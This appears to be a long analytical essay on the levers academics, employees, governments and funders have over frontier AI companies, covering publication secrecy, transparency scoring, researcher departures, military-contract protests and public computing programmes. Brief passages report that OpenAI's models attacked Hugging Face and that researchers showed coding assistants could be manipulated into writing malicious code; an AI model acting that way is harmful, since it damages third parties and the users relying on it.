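Academics have the most say where publishing depends on their unpaid work. In late 2017 the publisher Springer Nature announced *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a journal that would charge readers. The following spring Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor at Oregon State University, organised a pledge not to write, review or edit for it. More than 3,000 people signed, including employees of Google and Microsoft. There was a precedent from 2001, when forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned to support a free alternative, which became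 one of the field's leading journals.

*Nature Machine Intelligence* opened in January 2019 despite the boycott and found enough authors to survive. Most of the field's main results still appeared as preprints and conference papers, so they stayed free to read. The boycotters had some power because a journal needs authors and reviewers, and because they could publish elsewhere. They have no such power over a company that stops publishing, since it doesn't need them to write or review papers.

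Academics also moved first on impact statements. In March 2018 a group led by Brent Hecht of Northwestern University proposed that reviewers expect authors to discuss the harm their work might do. NeurIPS adopted the idea in 2020 and required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, then replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later. ICML, another leading conference, has since introduced impact statements of its own.

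The 2020 NeurIPS rule requiring impact statements was only partly academic pressure on companies, because three of the five people who chaired the conference that year worked for Google, DeepMind or Facebook. Companies also had little reason to resist. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its impact statement, and researchers doing purely theoretical work could state that it had no foreseeable consequences. There is little sign that the rule changed what companies worked on, although it did change what papers contained.

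Conferences have had more effect on code sharing. In 2019 NeurIPS began asking authors to submit their code, and the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to nearly three-quarters. But these rules bind only people who want to publish at a conference, and a frontier developer can announce a model on its own website.

### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. It acted on this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper but released only a version about a twelfth that size, explaining that people might use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages.

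Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of its language model GPT-2, and two of them undermined its plan to delay releasing the full version. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own replica, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. OpenAI released the original that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

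Few developers copied the staged release at the time, and OpenAI itself changed its approach with GPT-3 in 2020. It published a detailed paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model, which gave it income and lasting control over who used the model.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point, and that sharing so much in the past had been a mistake.

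Google followed within two months, leaving the number of parameters out of its report on the language model PaLM 2. Its 2022 paper on the original PaLM had given the number, 540 billion. Anthropic had never disclosed the size of its Claude models. But Meta published the weights of Llama 2 that July, so competition didn't force every company to become more secretive.

Academics did not respond to GPT-4 with a boycott like the one they organised in 2018. Refusing to study it would have hurt their own careers more than it hurt OpenAI. They also couldn't repeat what Gokaslan and Cohen had done, because training a model comparable to GPT-4 cost far more than any student could borrow.

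### DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind built its reputation on published science, so it had more to lose from secrecy than most. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the opening of the report, which relied on seven current and former research scientists. DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Management also stopped some papers, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

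One researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine Google publishing the Transformer now. A delay would have mattered less than not publishing at all. Google published the Transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model a year later. A six-month embargo might have delayed that release by six months. If Google had never published, OpenAI would have had to wait for a leak or for somebody else to have the idea.

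DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish unflattering results could do more damage to the scientific record. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* repeats a claim that it held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. Suppose a company compares its model with rivals' 20 times and wins 10. If it publishes eight of the wins and two of the losses, readers will think it wins 80% of the time, even though every paper is accurate. DeepMind reportedly also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain as an attempt to beat OpenAI.

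These accounts all trace back to one newspaper investigation. DeepMind didn't deny changing its rules. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the company said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

Secrecy no longer seems to hurt a company's recruitment much, though some researchers clearly resented DeepMind's new publication rules. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki Data, a British firm that sells such analysis, counted across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. But of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for publishing its methods.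 Staff who spoke to Nolan mentioned rivals' pay, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position.

### Release in stages, again

Staged release returned in 2026 with models that nobody outside the companies that built them could reproduce. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which is very good at finding security flaws, only to a small group of organisations so that they could strengthen their defences (Anews, *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful*, 2026). OpenAI had a similar plan for GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was weaker and students could overturn the plan by reproducing the model.

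The US government then began making some of these decisions itself. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including some of its own employees, from two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models worldwide, Sherwood News reported. Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman told his staff that officials would approve customers one by one during a preview. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim called this the clearest sign yet that the United States licenses frontier models in practice.

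Anthropic and OpenAI also sought considerable control over what outside evaluators publish about them, citing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since an evaluator with an employee's access could reveal a training method or a way around a safeguard. But a company that can veto a report for those reasons can also suppress one because it is embarrassing, and readers would have no way to tell which had happened.

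### What the publication counts show

By volume, AI research is still mostly academic. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia, 12.4% to government bodies and 11.5% to industry. Those percentages exclude papers whose authors' affiliations are unknown, which may be a large share. Stanford HAI couldn't assign a country to 39% of that year's papers. If it couldn't assign a sector to a similar share, it traced only about 41% of all AI papers to academia.

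Companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers from 2022, but only six of the top 100 from 2024. Companies may now be keeping their best work to themselves, especially as researchers who join them publish far less than before, but Stanford HAI's counting method makes that conclusion less certain.

Papers take time to gather citations, so the 2024 list is less settled than the 2022 list. Because every paper on the 2024 list is recent, this would favour universities only if company papers tend to gather citations more slowly. If they do, some company papers now just outside the top 100 will move up, and the figure of six will rise.

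Stanford HAI also has a separate category for papers that companies and universities write together, so the industry figure can fall even when companies contribute to as many papers as before. Suppose companies contribute to 25 of the top 100 papers each year. If they write 19 of them alone one year and six the next, and the rest with universities, the industry figure falls from 19 to six. In 2024, Google had authors on seven of the top 100 papers while the industry total was six, so it must have written at least one with a partner outside industry.

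Joint work with universities probably doesn't explain the whole drop, though, because its share of AI preprints barely changed between 2021 and 2025. The fall from 19 to six is moderate evidence that companies publish less of their most useful work.

The figures on training code are clearer because citations and joint authorship don't affect them. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without their training code, and only four came with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. A good technical report can make up for some missing code, but it won't usually let another team repeat the training.

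### How open the exceptions are

Chinese companies are the most important exception to the trend. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of leading models and describe their methods in technical reports, which is partly why Barnett could catalogue the techniques in DeepSeek-V3. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on its reasoning model R1. No closed frontier company had attempted peer review for a model of that kind.

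But a company can publish a model's weights without explaining where the model came from. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose, gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. Academics can download their models but can't inspect the training data. The companies also publish weights at least partly for commercial reasons, since free models win users from more expensive American ones, so they could stop if they took the lead.

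The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) goes further, releasing the weights, training data and code for its OLMo models. Ai2 is a non-profit with no model sales to protect. It made one of the 95 notable models of 2025, which shows that a capable model can be fully open but does little to make companies do the same. Businesses that build on other people's research may be better allies. The Information (2026) reported that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more open research instead of joining big technology companies.

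On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, so OpenAI could meet much of their field's standard of openness while giving AI researchers nothing they could use to build or examine the model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had made a similar announcement on social media in July, saying he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, points out that he didn't post a preprint first.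 A counterexample needs less explanation than most results, because others can verify it by calculation. Both announcements also advertised what the companies' models could do, so the companies gave up little by making them and may have gained customers.

### Whether scoring companies changes what they disclose

The Transparency Index is the most sustained academic attempt to make companies disclose more. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere ask 100 questions about each company, such as where it got its training data, how much computing power it used and whether outsiders tested the model for risks. Each satisfactory answer earns a point. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* presents the first edition, which covered ten companies in 2023.

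The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by academic researchers, scores AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. This is good evidence that the researchers had some influence, because they had asked companies to send them reports, and the companies used those reports to reveal things they had never published. On average, each company gave new information on 16.6 of the questions (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Several disclosed for the first time how much computing they had used for training. Other answers were easier to give, such as confirming that they hadn't paid people to create training data.

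In 2025 the average fell to 41, reversing most of the earlier gain, but the researchers had also rewritten the test. Of its 100 questions, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. Some were also stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing in general terms what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. A company could therefore have lost points even if it disclosed as much as the year before.

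Participation is a better sign of the companies' attitude, and it fell sharply. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted sent a report, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't regard itself as an AI developer. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing, energy use and emissions behind its model in 2024 but didn't do so for its 2025 model, even though it was among the highest scorers both times.

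The three top scorers in 2025 were IBM with 95, Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest this explains the high scores, because business customers have their own reasons to ask about a model's data and risks before they build on it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle, which may be because they want to avoid the embarrassment of coming last but see little benefit in coming first. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because the industry as a whole has no strong incentive either way.

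Wan and colleagues report that the Index still prompted some companies in 2025 to disclose how they protect their flagship model's weights from theft or unauthorised release. Eight of the 13 companies scored now disclose this. An earlier review of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to secure their weights found that 11 had published nothing about doing so by the end of 2024. Companies had few reasons to refuse when asked, because describing security measures reassures customers and reveals little to competitors.

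Academics have had much less success getting companies to publish information that could help a rival or expose them to criticism. In every edition of the Index, training data has been among the subjects companies are most secretive about, even though the Index has drawn publicity and lawmakers have used it. In 2025 only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat their tests of their models' capabilities. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

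## What researchers gain by leaving, refusing or speaking out

Companies don't need academics to approve what they publish, but they do need people who know how to build frontier models, and such people are scarce. These researchers can usually ask for more money, and they might also ask for a safety test or a promise not to sell their work to an army. High pay doesn't show that they can get these other things, since a company may pay so much because it wants them to work on its own plans.

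### What companies pay for

Akcigit and colleagues have the best figures on this market. They matched the papers of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States with Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings, so they could follow people who had stopped publishing. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry here means any employer except a university or similar college, so it includes hospitals as well as companies like Google.

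Pay diverged most at the top. In 2015 dollars, the threshold figures for the best-paid 1% were:

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Academia | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | about $1.5 million |

These sums leave out unexercised stock options, so the real gap was probably wider. Even so, only 3.4% of academic AI researchers left for industry each year by the early 2020s, up from 2.2% about a decade earlier. Those under 40 left at nearly twice that rate. The share of these younger researchers moving to large firms at least 20 years old rose from 2.6% a year to 3.8% after 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of that rise may only reflect its entry into this group of firms.

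Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with similar academics who changed universities. Relative to that group, those who moved to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year and earned 63% more. Their patents rose by 530%, but from a low base, since their chance of getting any patent in a given year rose by only six percentage points. The two groups' output had followed similar paths before the move, which makes it more likely that the new job caused the change. Still, some people may have chosen industry because they were already tired of writing papers.

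All these series end before ChatGPT appeared, so they miss the current boom and probably understate today's pay gap.

In *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed about 22,000 former students of some 2,000 leading AI scientists into American jobs. Their preliminary results show graduates spread across many sectors, including finance and manufacturing. Among those in industry, the share at big technology firms rose from about 10% in 2010 to 20.9% in 2023, so nearly four in five still worked elsewhere. With so many employers competing to hire, a researcher can easily leave a job she dislikes. But most of these graduates have no direct say in frontier development, because they don't work on it.

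### Leaving

Google DeepMind has lost some of the best-known people in the field. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which will start by automating machine-learning experiments, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Nolan reports that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left. By Zeki Data's count, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in spring 2023, but only two for each one who left by summer 2026.

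Many of them left for money, but some also disliked what DeepMind had become. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research organisation, then suddenly had to build products for Google.

Their leaving hasn't brought the old DeepMind back. On the day Dean's departure became public, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, handed daily control to Koray Kavukcuoglu. A source quoted in The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup* expected the change to make Gemini more product-oriented. Alphabet's shares fell 4%, but investors were worried that Google was falling behind, which gives its managers a reason to hurry. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described a similar problem, in which the people who care most about an organisation's decline leave first and it loses the ones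 who would have complained loudest.

Three in five people who left DeepMind over the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Their moves probably did not change what the industry as a whole was building.

A few star researchers can do more than that. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left early in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion in the first funding round of his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. With that much money, he can pursue a technical path that his old employer wouldn't. Discovery Loop's founders can too, though Google kept a stake as a founding investor and will supply their computing, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*.

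### Refusing

Google's staff won their best-known victory over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google signed the contract in September 2017. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen later resigned (Castelino, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, 2018). On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 (Bloomberg, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Google also promised not to build AI for weapons.

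The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google's promise had no legal force, and the company dropped it in 2025.

In April 2026 more than 560 Google employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. DeepMind staff organised the letter, and two-fifths of the signatories worked in Google's AI division, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). Google went ahead within days, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

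Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, finds that the staff's leverage now appears limited. This seems odd, because AI researchers are more valuable to Google than they were in 2018. A rough calculation suggests why.

Google publicly described Maven as a $9 million contract but expected it to grow to $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2018). If each departure in 2018 had cost Google $1 million in hiring and lost work, losing 250 people, or one in 16 of those who signed, would have cost as much as a year's revenue from the fully grown contract. In 2026 one in 16 signatories would have been only 35 people, and losing them would have cost $175 million even at $5 million each. By then Google had also seen the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, which puts its losses from that exclusion in the billions.

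The replacement costs are invented, and what happened to Anthropic might not have happened to Google. But the example shows how researchers can lose power as a group even as each becomes more valuable, if fewer people protest and the company has more to lose by giving in.

Individuals can still refuse on their own. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She had been working on electricity grids, so her departure didn't deprive Google of anything the Pentagon wanted.

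### Speaking out

Staff at rival companies can also try to act together. Early in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter on military AI, arguing that the Pentagon was playing each company off against the others. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wanted every company to know where the rest stood. Google later reached an agreement with the Pentagon, which suggests that solidarity among staff doesn't bind their employers.

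A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies a few days later. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of that research.

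The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, and they disagreed about what should come next. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped the tools wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

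The letter also had support from senior people at the labs, so it was not a revolt. Dario Amodei signed it, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment.

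Employers had been less comfortable with an earlier letter. In 2024, according to The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They wanted companies to give up a power over their own staff, whereas the 2026 signatories asked for something that would apply equally to their employers' rivals.

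John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed the 2026 letter, hoped it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. It may have done so, since by September Amodei and Altman were both talking publicly about pacing frontier AI development. But both had been involved in the letter, so it's hard to say whether the staff persuaded their leaders or the leaders recruited their staff. The companies paused that summer because of their own security failures. The US government has since agreed to talk to China about testing and emergencies, but it has shown no public sign of building tools to slow development.

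### What professors can still refuse

Insiders have most of this power because they can withhold something the company needs immediately. The clearest case came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The company would have been worth little without them, and Altman was back within five days. But the employees used their power to restore a chief executive, and most of the directors who had tried to restrain him lost their seats.

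OpenAI loses nothing when a professor refuses to work there if she wasn't going to anyway. But she trains people the company may want to hire, and she can tell them which employers to avoid or recommend them to an outside evaluator. That gives her some influence over a few careers, but her students don't have to follow her advice, and the best of them can earn several times her salary at the companies she tells them to avoid.

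Professors have more power over other universities. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI with the arms maker Hanwha Systems. In April more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre wouldn't develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance, and Walsh called off the boycott within days.

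The boycotters could withhold visits and joint research, which KAIST needed for its international standing. KAIST also gave up little by making the promise, because Shin said it had never intended to build such weapons. A frontier company depends far less on invitations from foreign professors. To put similar pressure on one, academics would have to stop sending it their students, but they have no right to decide where their students work.

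Some professors have influence because they also work for a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, and their data miss most consulting. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president at Meta. Professors with company jobs can raise outside concerns within the company, but they also have more to lose by criticising it.

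Insiders sometimes look to academics for help. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes trying and failing to stop the Pentagon deal from inside the company. He hoped to mobilise prominent academics at a conference and was disappointed by what he saw as their silence. This is only his account, and he considers whether they were saving their political capital for other causes. But he evidently thought a public statement from them would have made the deal harder to sign.

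### How companies can reduce this power

A company can delay a researcher's move to another employer. DeepMind has used non-compete clauses to keep some senior researchers on paid leave for up to a year, during which they can't take another job, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025). The clauses could delay a move to a university or a safety evaluator as well as to a rival. Google said it used them selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market. British courts will enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, but California's won't, so some researchers in Britain were considering moving to California. The clauses don't stop anyone from resigning in protest, and a year's pay may even make it easier, but they make researchers less attractive to rivals, who want people with fresh knowledge.

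Researchers left DeepMind in 2026 despite the clauses, but the lab can replace most of them. Zeki Data found that 19.2% of leavers specialised in large language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of joiners, and Nolan describes this as a net loss. But with two joiners for each leaver, DeepMind would gain about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost. It may still be worse off, since a new hire can't immediately replace someone who led Gemini. A threat to leave therefore carries much more weight from a few dozen people than from anyone else.

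Automation could weaken even those few. If AI cut the cost of losing a researcher from $5 million to $1 million, five times as many would have to threaten to leave to put the same pressure on a company. Automation may have the opposite effect for a while, by making people who can direct thousands of AI agents even harder to replace. But *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories do AI research themselves, says companies believe they could be close to automating that research. If the companies are right, researchers have more bargaining power now than they will later.

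## What public and philanthropic money can buy

A researcher who turns down a company still needs a salary and chips, and the money usually comes from a government or a foundation. Both spend far less on capital than the companies do, but they can pay for work that companies neglect, some of which is cheap.

### The computing gap

The usual figure for an academic's computing power is four GPUs. It comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a survey of AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use that many for days at a time for an experiment. Allen and Taufer (2026) still relied on the survey in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* in November 2026, adding that 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. The survey had only 50 respondents, who heard about it by word of mouth, on Twitter or in academic chat groups. People short of GPUs may have been more likely to answer.

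Hardware inventories show a similar pattern. Shared campus clusters typically have a few hundred data-centre GPUs, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) found an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users. Klyman and colleagues put the companies' advantage over universities at more than 1,000 to one in 2024.

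More chips wouldn't help every academic. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed American AI researchers for *Resource Democratization* and found them more worried about talent and data than about computing, except for those who already used a lot of computing. That survey is several years old. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found no consistent relationship between how many GPUs an institution had and how many papers it produced. Total computing power was a better predictor, especially for companies. Chips therefore matter most to the minority of academics who want to train large models or study their internals, who are also the academics most likely to affect frontier AI.

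### The public programmes

**The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)** matches researchers with computers that universities, federal agencies and companies already run. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists 1,360 H100-class GPUs at five centres, along with many older chips. Other scientists use the same machines. Applicants must work in the United States, write a proposal of under three pages, finish within 12 months and publish what they produce.

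*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes some of the projects. A service at Northeastern University will let researchers examine the internal calculations of large language models, and a team in Louisiana showed that an attacker could manipulate coding assistants into writing malicious code. Other projects use AI to identify crop pests or plan cancer treatment, without trying to change AI itself.

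NAIRR also depends on the companies. Dahan's January 2026 list shows cloud services from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as paused. Every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to machines, and applicants can hide a proposal from the companies only if they ask solely for government-funded resources. A professor who wants OpenAI credits to test the company's models may therefore have to show OpenAI her plan first.

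In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, for a centre to run NAIRR. The money covers coordination, a portal and user support. NSF is also starting a $100 million programme of up to ten regional hubs. This will pay mainly for coordination and training, and NSF expects states, donors and companies to help provide the computers. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that NAIRR still has no permanent status in law.

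**Isambard-AI**, in Bristol, is the UK's largest public AI supercomputer. It cost £225 million, opened fully in July 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU of the same generation as the H100. Academics and smaller companies can apply for time, and the AI Security Institute also has access. The government awards the largest allocations through competitions. Early projects included adapting one of Nvidia's open models to reason in Welsh.

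**Europe's AI factories** combine public supercomputers with staff who help people use them. The EU had chosen 19 by October 2025. Start-ups and small companies get free computing time, and researchers get access through separate routes. The largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 GH200 chips. Researchers used an older supercomputer in Barcelona to train EuroLLM, an open model that covers all 24 of the EU's official languages. The European Commission also wants "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each.

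**California's CalCompute** is still a plan. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, creates a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and report by 1 January 2027. But it takes effect only once the legislature provides money, and the state would still have to find money for the chips after the report. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, said nobody had been appointed because there was no funding.

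About 20 community college districts and university campuses in California already share AI computing over an existing fibre network, according to CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). The University of Utah has its own $50 million supercomputer, paid for by donors and the public sector. Utah News Dispatch's *University of Utah’s ‘AI supercomputer’ debuts among fastest systems in the world* (2026) reports that the university hopes to use it for research on cancer, Alzheimer's and genetics.

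### What 5,000 accelerators can do

Suppose a government gave one research group 5,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) for 90 days. If each performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum, the total is

5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶. The group could therefore come close to GPT-4's training compute but would reach only about a thirtieth of Grok 4's. The same sum for other machines, treating every chip as equally fast, gives:

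| Machine | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Grok 4's training compute compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical academic's GPUs | 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 40,000 times as much |
| Harvard's 2023 purchase | 384 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 420 times |
| NAIRR's H100-class chips | 1,360 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 120 times |
| The example | 5,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 32 times |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 7 times |

The first row makes academics look better equipped than they are, because their GPUs are often much slower than an H100. The NAIRR row is calculated as if five centres could work as one machine, which they can't.

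With as much compute as GPT-4 used, a group that knew the current training methods could train a far better model than GPT-4, because those methods have improved so much since 2023. But Allen and Taufer report that the training compute of notable models has been doubling about every five months. If that has continued since Grok 4 appeared in July 2025, the largest runs now use about ten times as much compute as Grok 4 did. The group would need nearly eight years on its 5,000 chips to match even Grok 4's training compute.

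The machine could support a great deal of research below the frontier. If Barnett's trend holds, the median pre-training innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, so the machine could run five such experiments at once. Researchers could also use it to run the largest open models and examine their internal workings. They could keep a model unchanged for the length of a study, which Chris Lupo of Cal Poly San Luis Obispo told CalMatters was one attraction of running models on campus.

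Switzerland has shown what a concentrated allocation can produce. One respondent to *$100K or 100 Days* mentioned that the country's universities would soon share 10,000 H100s. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, with its weights, training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so that is

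6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or two-fifths of the budget in the example. Apertus doesn't compete with the leading closed models, but academics can trace what it learned to the text it learned from, which they can't do with GPT-6 Astra.

Most programmes give each project a much smaller share of their machines. The EU's fast route for companies offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 5,000 chips for ten hours. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calculated in 2024 that the initial NAIRR machines had the power of about 5,000 H100s on paper, but the time allocated to AI projects came to only 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That was enough to train GPT-3.5 once if a single project had received all of it. Nearly nine-tenths of the capacity came from one supercomputer that was due to retire that October.

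Helping hundreds of teams is a reasonable use of public money and trains many students, but it is a poor way to test whether a new kind of model works at scale. Ellen Zegura, then running NSF's computing directorate, accepted that the agency would be priced out of the very top but said researchers had to be "in shooting distance" (FedScoop, *NSF's AI agenda*). On these figures, there may be enough chips for researchers to get that close, but only if governments let a few groups use thousands of them for months.

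### Coefficient Giving

Philanthropists mostly buy people's time. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, mainly distributes the money of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, made its best-known AI grant to a frontier company, promising OpenAI $30 million over three years. Its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it mainly wanted a say in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, including Dario Amodei, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

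The grant may have sped up AI development. It made up nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it raised in donations as a non-profit. Without it, OpenAI might have grown more slowly or turned to investors earlier, though Microsoft soon invested far more, $1 billion in 2019.

The board seat gave the funder a vote on who ran OpenAI, which no professor had. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, who had once worked for him, joined that year and was among the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. The employees' revolt showed that this vote had little power without the support of people OpenAI couldn't replace. The grant bought a chance to change the conditions under which AI was developed, but very little came of it.

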